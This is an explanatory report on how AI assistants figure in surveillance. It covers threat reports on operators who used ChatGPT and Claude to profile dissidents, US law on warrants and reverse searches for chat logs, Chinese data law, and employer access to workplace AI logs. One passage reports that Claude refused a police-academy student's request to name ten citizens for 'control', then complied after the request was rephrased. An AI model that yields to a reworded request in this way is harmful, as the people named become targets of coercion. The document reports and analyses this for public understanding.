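OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on people they have banned for misusing their assistants. These reports give an unusually close view of officials and contractors using ChatGPT or Claude to plan, build or run surveillance of other people. The targets had mostly written on social media, and the reports on these operations do not describe anyone searching the targets' own conversations with an assistant.

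OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) concerns accounts that probably belonged to users in China. The users asked ChatGPT to debug code and polish sales pitches for a tool that would scan X, Facebook, Reddit and similar platforms, especially for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. According to the pitches, the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify this or tell whether anyone had deployed the code. To analyse posts, the code most often used Llama 3.1 8B, the small model that did poorly on single Reddit texts in the tests by Lee and colleagues. But recognising a call to a march is easier than guessing someone's political party, so the tool may have worked well enough.

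In October 2025, OpenAI described a user who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan six platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. A second proposal, for a Uyghur warning system, would have compared transport bookings with police records. ChatGPT did not carry out the monitoring in either case, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government body had used the tools. OpenAI thought the pattern looked more like individual officials trying out ChatGPT than an institution adopting it.

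The requests continued into 2026. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, whose vocabulary matched that of the public security system. They asked ChatGPT to outline a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out risk alerts. Chinese security agencies use the term "key persons" for people on their watchlists. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words on storing and managing the data but did not suggest how to collect it.

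OpenAI's February 2026 report gives the best sense of scale. The user with links to law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what they called "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party. One report claimed 300 operators in a single province, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The operators used AI for monitoring and profiling, apparently running models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines. If the figures are right, the work still needed many staff despite the AI. The figures come from the user, and an official reporting to superiors has reasons to exaggerate, but OpenAI found online traces that matched several of the operations described, including fake obituaries of a living dissident. The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China, again over a public post, a pro-Taiwan tweet she was suspected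 of writing.

Anthropic's cases go further, because some of the operators had Claude do the sorting itself:

| Operation | Records it drew on | What Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial platform aimed at Iran and the Gulf | Social media posts | Labelled authors by group, location and political leaning | Pilot stage |
| Two Iranian security units | 155,216 tweets and identities harvested from social networks | Analysed posts and wrote software | In use |
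| Chinese police and state security offices | Social media, news and a government database | Wrote reports and suggested measures against individuals | In use |
| Malian state intelligence platform | Call records, texts, voice calls and state registries | Wrote software | Deployed without Claude |

The operator of the commercial platform gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), location and political leanings, with a confidence rating for every answer. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. Anthropic found no evidence that the customers had used the later stages of the system against real people before it banned the account.

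The Iranian units were already operating. One claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year, and it analysed tweets to compile a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units supplied data to a case-management system called Arman. Each person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts next to a tab labelled "action", so an office that controlled both could easily go from profiling someone to acting against them.

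A police academy student in China used Claude to write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". That term could mean intercepting people on their way to file a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning, or monitoring their movements and communications. Claude refused an earlier version of the request but complied when the student rephrased it. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten people.

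The Malian platform covered roughly 25 million SIM cards, nearly everyone in the country with a phone. It could write a dossier on any number an intelligence officer entered, and a consultant had removed the step requiring a warrant. It also flagged people who used encryption or a VPN, a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Of all the known systems, this one looks most like a search of an entire country. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform ran on local models and kept operating without Claude.

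These reports have limits as evidence. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), by the anoni.net community, summarises an analysis of Anthropic's report by three researchers at Citizen Lab, a group that investigates digital surveillance. The researchers point out that one company can see only what happens on its own service, that Anthropic made some attributions with low confidence, and that its report does not show that any of this reconnaissance led to a physical attack. Operators who use only local models will never appear in such reports, so the known cases probably understate how common the practice is.

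*HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #1* (Vachon, 2025), from the Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, describes a Turkish system that links new entries in the national court database to organisations already classed as terrorist, before any judge has considered the case. It also describes a Russian system, known from leaked documents, for identifying "disloyal and destructive" people, mainly through facial recognition. The newsletter gives little detail on either system, and neither, as described, uses chatbot logs.

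### American screening of visa holders

Since 2019 the US State Department has required most visa applicants to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In March 2025, officials told Axios that a programme called "Catch and Revoke" would use AI to help review the accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support of Hamas. That June the department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public.

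It is less clear how much of the selection AI has done. Peter Hatch, a senior immigration official, testified in July 2025 at a Boston trial over the deportation of pro-Palestinian students and academics. He described a team of analysts who had worked through more than 5,000 names. Many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website that publishes profiles of people it accuses of hostility to Israel. The team wrote reports on between 100 and 200 people. On this evidence, officials began largely with names that activists had already compiled, and human analysts wrote up the cases.

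The announced programme and the testimony both concerned public speech and protest, not conversations with AI assistants. The base-rate problem still applies, because few of the tens of thousands of students are likely to support Hamas, and a classifier could easily mistake criticism of Israel, news reporting or a quotation for support. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2026 dispute between the government and Anthropic reportedly arose partly because the company did not want its products used for mass surveillance of Americans.

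### Searches of chat logs themselves

The threat reports themselves are the clearest examples of companies searching assistant conversations for a particular kind of user. OpenAI and Anthropic identified the operators among their own customers and reconstructed the operations from what those customers had typed. The user who asked ChatGPT to polish secret status reports gave OpenAI a detailed account of the work. The companies were looking for acts, such as requesting a surveillance tool, and responded by closing accounts and sometimes passing information to the authorities. The same ability to review conversations could be used to search for opinions, though the results would be much harder to check.

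The Chinese government could carry out such a search more directly. Vachon writes that Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence, so the authorities could obtain prompts and chat histories without a warrant from DeepSeek, a Chinese company with a popular assistant. Vachon also says the government has used DeepSeek's models for mass surveillance and for tracking dissidents. But using a company's model to analyse social media is different from searching its users' conversations, and Vachon's newsletter gives no example of the authorities identifying a dissenter from DeepSeek's logs.

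## How governments obtain conversations

An American agency that wants to read Ruth's conversations can look on her own devices or on OpenAI's servers. Searching a device can be easier. The Congressional Research Service describes a vandalism case in which, police say, the suspect gave them a passcode and agreed to a search of the phone. Officers found questions to ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. To get the same text from OpenAI, officials need either a legal demand or the company's cooperation, and what they must prove depends on the method they use.

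### When the law protects a conversation

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". Police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. A judge can issue one only after finding probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe specifically what officers may look for. But these rules apply only if reading Ruth's log on OpenAI's computers counts as a search.

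For decades, the Constitution probably would not have protected Ruth's questions. Under the third-party doctrine, a person generally loses constitutional privacy in information voluntarily given to a company. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in two cases from the 1970s, which allowed police to obtain, without a warrant, a man's cheques and deposit slips from his bank and, from a phone company, the numbers another man had dialled. Read literally, the doctrine covers all of Ruth's questions, because she voluntarily typed them into a company's system.

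In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court declined to apply the doctrine to phone-company records that placed a suspect near a string of robberies. It reasoned that a log of someone's movements reveals far more than a cheque does, and that people do not really choose to share it, because phones generate it automatically and are hard to do without in modern life. The Court called its ruling narrow, and lower courts had to work out which other records it covered.

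In 1986, senators worried that data stored on other companies' computers might have no constitutional protection, and Congress passed the Stored Communications Act, which limits what communications and cloud-storage companies may disclose. Officials need a warrant for recent content, such as the text of an email, but the act allows weaker legal demands for basic customer records and some older content. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that using the weaker demands to get the content of older emails is unconstitutional. Since then, large technology companies have generally insisted on a warrant for all content.

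Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the act covers messages to a machine, like Ruth's, even though Congress had messages between people in mind. For over 20 years, she points out, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communications and typed search queries as content. Federal investigators seem to agree, since they cited the act in a 2025 application for ChatGPT data, although Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

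In practice, the companies' own policies matter a great deal. In its published policy for government agencies, OpenAI (2026) promises to release conversations to American police only for "a valid warrant or equivalent". xAI, which makes Grok, has a vaguer policy that mentions a subpoena, a court order or a warrant.

### Warrants and subpoenas for a known user

Investigators who already have a suspect can ask for a warrant that names the suspect's account. The FBI obtained one person's prompts to Grok this way. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026), an article for lawyers, describes a Manhattan case from June 2026, *United States v. Kim*, in which a man charged with securities fraud tried to block a warrant for his ChatGPT records. He said he had used AI tools to research his case, so the records would expose his defence. The judge let the warrant stand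 without deciding whether any of the material was privileged, and left him free to claim privilege over particular items later. In an earlier Manhattan case, a federal judge ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. There are proposals for a separate chatbot privilege, but none is law.

Asking about a union is not a crime, so police could not get a warrant for Ruth's log on that ground. They could get one if her hospital accused her of stealing payroll data and evidence supported the accusation. Unless the judge limited the warrant by date or subject, officers searching the log for evidence of the theft would also read about her heart medication, her two colleagues and her sister's immigration case.

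A subpoena is much easier to obtain than a warrant. Prosecutors, grand juries and some agencies can issue one without a judge's prior approval, and the information sought need only be relevant to an investigation, although the company can ask a court to cancel the subpoena. Officials can use a subpoena to get a user's name, email address, payment details and transaction history from OpenAI, but not conversations. For more detailed account records, they can seek an intermediate kind of court order under the Stored Communications Act by offering specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

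Officials can sometimes already read what a person wrote and want only the author's name. *US demands Reddit unmask ICE critic, summons firm to grand jury* describes how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) tried for more than a month to identify an anonymous critic. The Department of Homeland Security sent Reddit a summons, and the user asked a federal court in California to block it. The government then turned to a grand jury in Washington, which ordered Reddit to supply a wide range of personal data. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Wants to Know Who on Reddit, X Criticizes ICE’s Tactics* describes the use of grand juries against such critics as an escalation. Officials could also use a grand jury to identify someone who anonymously published a conversation with ChatGPT.

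OpenAI promises to notify users like Ruth before it complies with a demand for their data, unless the law forbids it or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. But courts often order companies to keep demands secret. Police can also ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, renewable once, while they seek a warrant. If Ruth deleted her chats during that time, OpenAI could still have a copy.

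OpenAI's Irish company serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. It requires Irish agencies to have an order from an Irish judge and usually sends other governments through diplomatic channels. The American company may answer some foreign demands directly if OpenAI decides that they are valid in the country concerned and consistent with American law and international human rights norms.

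### The Maine warrant

In a reverse search, investigators start with something a person typed or a place they visited, and ask a company which users match. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known American example involving ChatGPT, after a federal court in Maine unsealed the papers.

Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, had been trying since 2019 to identify the administrator of hidden websites carrying child sexual abuse material. In chats with an undercover agent, the administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and shared two prompts, both unrelated to the crimes, and some of the replies. In one prompt, from about April 18, 2025, the administrator asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character in Star Trek. The other produced a poem that Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*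 describes as "Trump-style". The agents obtained a warrant that ordered OpenAI to find the account behind these exchanges and disclose the user's name, login details, IP addresses and session history for that April. Brewster reported that they also wanted the user's other conversations and payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public.

Accounts differ on how much the ChatGPT data helped. heise online's *Precedent* presents it as the way agents identified the man, and Abdalla writes that the request helped to solve the case. But according to Brewster, agents identified him from what he had told them about his own life. The warrant therefore shows that a court will authorise a search by prompt and that OpenAI can respond to one, but not that such a search can identify an unknown person.

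Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, judges that the warrant was properly limited, because investigators had good evidence against one person and it is very unlikely that anyone else had typed the same prompt and received the same long replies. She contrasts this with a warrant for everyone who searched Google for an address where a fire later broke out. Those people might include the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

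### Searching for questions about protest, abortion or immigration

A warrant like the one in Maine needs only a prompt, a time period and a crime, so investigators could use one to ask about a demonstration instead of Sherlock Holmes. Suppose 5,000 people ask an assistant about the route of a lawful march and 10 of them later damage property. A demand for the accounts of everyone who asked would expose the other 4,990, including demonstrators, reporters and residents who wanted to avoid the traffic. The police would have a list of people interested in the protest even if they never found the 10 who damaged property.

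Where a state bans abortion, helping someone get one can be a crime, so a prosecutor could seek the accounts of people who asked how to order abortion pills. Entering the United States without permission is also a federal crime, which could justify a search for people who asked about living there without papers. Ruth might appear in those results because she pasted in her sister's letter. A language model would broaden such searches, since it could look for everyone who raised a subject, whatever words they used.

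A judge has to approve the warrant, and might find no probable cause against thousands of people whose only link to the crime is that they asked a question. OpenAI's policy also requires that a demand "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". A request for everyone who asked about a march would not do that. But a policy cannot override a valid court order, and Pfefferkorn doubts that all judges will be strict. She also warns that prosecutors might look for a sympathetic one. She reasons that if OpenAI could find one account from a prompt, it could probably produce a list of many.

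A new kind of government demand can spread quickly, as happened with Google's location data. Google received its first warrant for data on everyone near a crime scene in 2016. It received 982 such warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, and at one point they made up over a quarter of all the American warrants it received. In July 2025 the company moved the data to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these warrants. To do the same, AI companies would have to give up access to logs that they now use to run memory, look for abuse and train models.

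### *Chatrie v. United States*

The Supreme Court's first ruling on a reverse search came from one of these location warrants. In 2019 an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant requiring Google to report every phone with Location History switched on that had been within 150 metres of the credit union during a particular hour. Google supplied data on 19 users without their names. Police asked for two hours of movements for nine of them, then for the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

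In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that police had conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six justices in the majority, compared Google's Location History to a personal journal because users consulted and edited it. She also likened it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered the data by switching the feature on. Kagan replied that nearly everything on a smartphone requires a similar step, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". She gave no weight to the fact that police had taken only two hours of data, since even that could show who had attended a political rally.

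Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the records as Chatrie's property. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete them, and Google had promised to protect them from unauthorised access.

Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, saw little difference between Google and a bank. Chatrie had let the company use his movements for its own business in exchange for a service, and about two-thirds of Google's account holders did not use the feature. Alito also saw no clear limit to the majority's reasoning. He thought the third-party doctrine plainly covers someone's Google search history, but that courts could not tell from the decision whether police would now need a warrant for it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had disclosed his public movements voluntarily.

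None of the opinions mentions chatbots. But a conversation log resembles a journal at least as closely as a list of map coordinates does, and it consists largely of the user's own words. WilmerHale, a law firm that filed a brief in the case, concludes in *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* that the reasoning could protect many kinds of personal material stored online. Suarez and Mieczkowski are more cautious. They point out that *Chatrie* is a decision about location and advise lawyers to rely on it together with *Warshak*, which protected the content of stored email.

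It is less clear whether the Fourth Amendment protects other parts of a profile. Ruth can read and edit some of what the assistant remembers about her, as Chatrie could edit his location records. But she cannot see an estimate of her age or a safety flag on her account, and might not think of either as hers. The government could argue that these are the company's own business records. Her lawyer could reply that the Court protected the records in *Carpenter*, which phone users never look at either.

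OpenAI already asks for a warrant, but a constitutional requirement would be more durable. Congress can amend the Stored Communications Act and OpenAI can rewrite its policy, but neither can remove a constitutional right. Courts can also exclude evidence because police breached the Fourth Amendment, which they do not normally do for a breach of the act. However, prosecutors can usually keep the evidence if officers relied in good faith on a warrant that later proves invalid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) therefore predicts that Chatrie himself will gain nothing from winning.

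The Court also sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the warrant's later stages were invalid, because they let the police choose whose data to examine further without returning to a judge. Police at first wanted more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

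Lower courts had already disagreed about reverse searches. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was a general warrant, the kind of open-ended search authority that the Fourth Amendment was meant to abolish. Colorado's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the state constitution protects the privacy of Google searches, and that judges must examine warrants for them with special care because searching is a form of expression. The lead opinion in a December 2025 Pennsylvania Supreme Court case found no such privacy in ordinary searches.

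Courts have not settled whether the Constitution requires a warrant for chatbot logs. The Manhattan rulings did not resolve the question, and Suarez and Mieczkowski, writing two weeks after *Chatrie*, knew of no binding decision from the Supreme Court or the federal appeals court that covers Florida. A reverse search for everyone who asked about a march would also raise the question of whether any warrant could make it reasonable.

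### Emergencies and reports to the police

OpenAI can also release conversations without going through a court. In an emergency request, police ask for data that they say could prevent a death or serious injury, and explain why there is no time to obtain an order. The company may disclose the data if it believes in good faith that the danger is real and the data is necessary. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received.

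A provider can also approach the police itself. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies from volunteering the content of communications to the government, with exceptions that include emergencies and child abuse. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews the reports and passes them to police. These reports can name the user. OpenAI made 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic made 15,079 (Anthropic, 2026). Several reports can concern the same person, so the number of users involved is smaller.

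For other crimes, companies have more discretion. *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*, a summary by the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions, says that since July 2026 Anthropic's policy has allowed the company to share consumers' conversations with police without a court order, based on its own "good faith belief". The policy does not cover business accounts. It also cannot override the act's limits on sharing content, though a company might argue that users consented by accepting the policy.

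The British Columbia case described earlier, in which a banned user later committed a mass shooting, made these rules a public controversy. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged her messages about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees discussed what to do and that some wanted to alert the Canadian police. But OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer cases to the police that involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, and managers decided that hers did not. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack and later found that she had opened a second account.

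Neither Canadian nor American law had required OpenAI to report her. Under pressure from Canadian ministers, the company promised to loosen its rule so that a case could qualify even if the user had not named a target, method and time. It said it would have referred her account under the new standard.

People who favour reporting can point out that the company judged the warning serious enough to ban her. In many American states, a therapist who learns of a serious threat to an identifiable person has a duty to protect that person, and it seems odd to expect less of a company that employs staff to read alarming messages. A police visit is unpleasant, but the harm it might prevent is far worse.

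Opponents worry about everyone else who writes about violence, including novelists, frightened people and people who are merely angry. A system that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would flag 12,000 people. Human reviewers would clear many of them, but reviewers see only a transcript and may fear missing a killer. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental-health crisis can make matters worse, and people who expect to be reported may stop talking about violent thoughts. A report also gives police material they would otherwise need a warrant to get.

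It is uncertain whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Police had already visited the family's home several times over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there that they later returned to their owner. A report might have led them to act differently, or they might have just added it to their existing file. The case is a good argument for reporting specific signs of violence, with human review and a record of each decision. It gives much less support to reporting political anger, which is far more common and which governments may want to know about for reasons other than preventing violence.

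### Buying data and secret orders

Some government agencies believe they need no warrant for data that anyone can buy. *Chatrie* does not settle this, because Google supplied the data in that case under a legal order. A court brief quoted in MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026) argues that the Defense Department and other agencies collect Americans' data in bulk, partly by buying it. The Stored Communications Act prevents OpenAI from simply selling conversations to the government, but it does not generally stop a data broker from selling information from other sources.

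In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with millions of users, was copying what people wrote to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and sharing it with an affiliated data broker. There is no public evidence that a government bought any of this data.

National-security investigators have two further tools, both usually secret. With a national security letter, the FBI can demand limited information about a customer's identity without asking a judge, as long as a senior official certifies that it is relevant to an investigation of terrorism or spying. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can also obtain conversations. To target someone in the United States, it must normally show a special court probable cause to believe that the person is a foreign power or its agent. For foreigners abroad,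 the act has allowed the government to compel American companies to hand over conversations under programmes that the court reviews as a whole, without approving each target. A dissident in Cairo who uses ChatGPT therefore has less protection from American intelligence agencies than Ruth does.

Both laws bar the government from targeting Americans solely for activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest. But people who never learn of an order have little chance to complain that officials broke this rule.

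### How often governments ask

OpenAI reports few government requests for user data, but the number is growing quickly. It received 8 requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Over the same three periods, requests for other account data rose from 29 to 224 to 620, and emergency requests rose from 0 to 10 to 28.

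OpenAI received 146 content requests in six months, about one for every 8 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. But content requests nearly doubled between the last two periods, while weekly users grew by about half in roughly a year. In late 2025, OpenAI supplied data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, covering 84 accounts, and to 146 of the 224 requests for other data, covering 307 accounts.

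Anthropic's numbers are lower still. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 2 requests for content, which concerned 8 accounts, and complied with both. It also received 20 requests for other data and supplied some data in response to 7 of them. Police also asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts while they sought legal authority. Some of those accounts may have been covered by the other requests.

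On these figures, an ordinary user is very unlikely to have had a conversation disclosed in response to a police demand. But an average over all users is a poor guide to the risk for a dissenter. The reports also do not include which agencies made the requests, what crimes they were investigating, or whether any request started with a prompt and sought whoever wrote it, instead of naming a user. A reverse search of this kind would count as a single request even if it exposed thousands of people, although the number of accounts, where a company publishes it, would give some indication of the scale.

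The counts also leave out conversations that police take from a phone, data that agencies buy, and demands to an employer that holds a business account. Anthropic says it encourages agencies to go to business customers directly. The counts don't include reports that a company makes on its own initiative either. OpenAI's child-safety reports alone outnumbered all the government requests it listed for the first half of 2026 by about 160 to one.

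The public can see least about secret national-security orders, because American law lets companies report them only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 such demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. Anthropic reports between 0 and 99 for all of 2024, and publishes the figure a year late. Each company could have received no secret orders, or more of them than it received from ordinary police for content.

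### DeepSeek and Chinese law

DeepSeek tells users of its assistant that it stores their data in China. China's detailed privacy laws restrict what companies do with personal information, but they restrict the state much less. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to cooperate with state intelligence, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when police or state security officers seek data to protect national security or investigate a crime. Officers need approval from within the state's security apparatus, but no independent judge has to find probable cause.

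China also requires AI providers to report users for illegal activity, while OpenAI can in most cases choose whether to do so. Under 2023 rules on generative AI, a provider that discovers such activity must act against the user's account, keep the records and inform the authorities. Chinese prosecutors use offences such as "inciting subversion of state power" and "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" against people for what they say, so the duty to report can extend to dissent. A user in China would also find it hard to stay anonymous, since online services there must verify people's identities, usually through a phone number.

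There is little evidence of what the Chinese authorities have done with DeepSeek's logs. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that the company was sharing user information with China's surveillance network, but published no proof. That year South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The transfer breached users' privacy, but it does not show that the Chinese state read the prompts. DeepSeek publishes no count of Chinese government requests comparable to OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot tell how common they are.

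The danger to a user depends on which governments can reach them. Chinese officials have little interest in a payroll clerk in Ohio and little power over her, but they could use a similar log to threaten a Uyghur student in Germany whose parents live in Xinjiang. American police would find it harder to get Ruth's questions from DeepSeek than from OpenAI, because Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign police without official permission. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download, and a person who runs one on their own computer does not have to send the company any conversations.

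## How employers could use conversations and inferred traits

An employer may not need a warrant or subpoena to read what its staff ask an assistant. If the hospital where Ruth works pays for her account, the vendor gives the hospital tools to search it. If she uses her own account, the hospital's access depends largely on whose computer she uses.

### Accounts the employer provides

The main vendors explain in their guides for administrators what a business customer can retrieve:

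| Product | What the employer can retrieve | How long it remains available |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Conversations, files and memories | 30 days, or longer if the employer downloads it |
| Claude Enterprise | Chats, files, projects and transcripts of work in other apps | Depends on the employer's settings; incognito chats last at least 30 days |
| Gemini app for business | Prompts and replies | As long as the employer's rules or a legal hold require |
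| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Prompts and replies | As long as the employer's rules or a legal hold require |

Privacy features in AI assistants often do not stop employers from reading their employees' conversations. Employees can lock a ChatGPT conversation with a PIN, but locked chats still appear in the logs that employers can download, according to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*. Claude's incognito mode keeps a conversation out of the user's own history but not out of the employer's exports, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. Anthropic's *Compliance API* also covers sessions on an employee's own machine, including those in Claude's browser extension, if the employee has signed in with a work account.

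Deleting a conversation may not hide it from an employer either. Google lets administrators search Gemini conversations by user and date, across units of up to 5,000 people (Google, 2025). Since June 2026, administrators have also been able to place a legal hold on the conversations. If an employee deletes a chat under a hold, it disappears from the employee's screen, but administrators can still see it (Google, 2026). Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and replies into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. The copies remain after the employee leaves if the employer's rules require it.

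Ruth's supervisor could not normally open these records. Among OpenAI's business customers, only a workspace owner can grant access to messages. According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only one person, the Primary Owner, can turn on the equivalent access. These limits protect Ruth from a curious supervisor but not from the hospital's management, because the owner works for the hospital.

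### Personal accounts on work devices

If Ruth signs in to her own ChatGPT account on a hospital laptop, the hospital cannot get her log from OpenAI's business tools, but it can record what she types on the laptop. Microsoft's Purview compliance tools can capture, search and store prompts and replies from the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Copilot. The employer has to pay for the service, enrol the device and switch on a policy that captures content. Capture on the device works only in Microsoft's Edge browser, though employers can also inspect traffic on their network. Without this setup, the hospital may learn only that Ruth visited ChatGPT, unless other software records her keystrokes or screen.

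A work laptop can also expose conversations held elsewhere. If Ruth stays signed in to the assistant, anyone who can unlock the laptop can read her whole chat history, including questions about unions that she asked at home.

### Personal accounts at home

When Ruth uses her own account, laptop and internet connection, the hospital has no technical way to see her conversations unless she has installed its management software or shared a chat publicly. The hospital could try to get them through a lawsuit. OpenAI (2026) accepts civil demands for user data only through California courts or, for European users, through Irish legal procedures. It notifies users where it can, and may object if the requester has not first tried to get the material from the user. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, a civil subpoena cannot force OpenAI to hand over the content,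 and the hospital would have to persuade a court to order Ruth to produce it.

Employers can also buy information about workers. *Who's Got the Power* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), a paper from two advocacy groups, notes that many data brokers registered in California and Texas sell information on union activity. It acknowledges that nobody has firmly established that anti-union consultants buy from brokers.

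### What AI could find in workplace messages

An employer could search assistant logs for signs of discontent, union organising, pregnancy, illness or plans to leave, but it could also search email and services such as Slack and Teams. A classifier trained on examples might flag an invitation to meet after work and compare pay, even if the message does not mention a union. A language model can combine several messages, such as a question about parental leave, a request to stop lifting boxes and a new monthly appointment, and suggest that the writer is pregnant even if none of them mentions pregnancy.

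Microsoft's ready-made classifiers include ones for harassment, threats, sabotage and unauthorised disclosure, but none for union activity, pregnancy, unhappiness at work or plans to leave. Its healthcare classifier detects content about diagnoses and treatment, so it could pick up an employee's questions about an illness.

Microsoft (2022) announced a "Leavers" classifier to detect messages in which people said they intended to quit, on the theory that departing staff might take data with them. Two months later it dropped the plan and thanked customers for their feedback. But Microsoft lets employers train their own English-language classifiers from sample messages that do and do not belong to a category. An employer with enough examples of resignation or union talk could try to train a classifier to detect it, although Microsoft does not sell one.

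Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, which owns Slack, said on a podcast that he asks Slack's AI tool, Slackbot, questions including "What are my employees upset about?" Entrepreneur's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff Uses AI to Monitor Employee Conversations* does not report that he asked for names. A company called Aware has sold similar analysis of employee messages for years. Field's 2024 CNBC report, *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI*, listed some of its customers. Fox Business' *These major companies are using AI to snoop through employees’ messages* reported that, by the company's own count, its analysis covered up to 20 billion messages from over 3 million employees.

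Aware's chief executive said the results would not contain names. 9to5Mac's *AI monitoring employees for ‘thought crimes’ in apps like Slack and Zoom* quotes an example in which a client might learn that workers over 40 in one part of the country disliked a new policy. That result is fairly anonymous in a region with thousands of such workers, but it comes close to identifying them in an office with only three.

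Searching for named individuals also runs into the base-rate problem. Suppose 100 of a company's 5,000 employees are pregnant, and a tool finds 80 of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It flags 325 people, and only about a quarter of them are pregnant. A manager who quietly passed over everyone on the list for promotion would harm 245 people who are not pregnant.

### What employers are known to have done

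There is no confirmed case of an employer searching its staff's assistant logs for dissenters. As of September 2026, no employer had been shown to have disciplined anyone for what they typed into a workplace AI tool, according to *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026).

IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) describes a Dutch case from two months later. An employer looked through the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found that he had been asking ChatGPT how to negotiate a severance deal, and dismissed him on the spot. A court ruled that the chats did not justify the dismissal and awarded him £6,517.42. The employer weaponised the chats, but it searched one worker's laptop rather than the whole workforce's conversations.

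There is much more evidence about employers' use of other records. Illingworth describes how BT, the British telecoms company, reviewed three months of Teams messages after a single complaint and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won their tribunal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553, but it took them a year. Steffens testified to a US House committee that corporations routinely scan workers' email for terms that might indicate union organising.

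Frerick and colleagues describe several attempts to predict union organising. In 2021 a consultancy, IRI, gathered details about hospital employees, including their temperament, ethnicity, finances, health and spouse's job, and scored them on how likely they were to support a union. Whole Foods reportedly ranked its stores by union risk, using more than two dozen measures such as staff turnover, racial diversity and distance from a union office. IRI's scores are much closer to what Ruth might fear, because they rated individuals. A few months of her conversations with an AI assistant would supply most of the same details, some of them in her own words.

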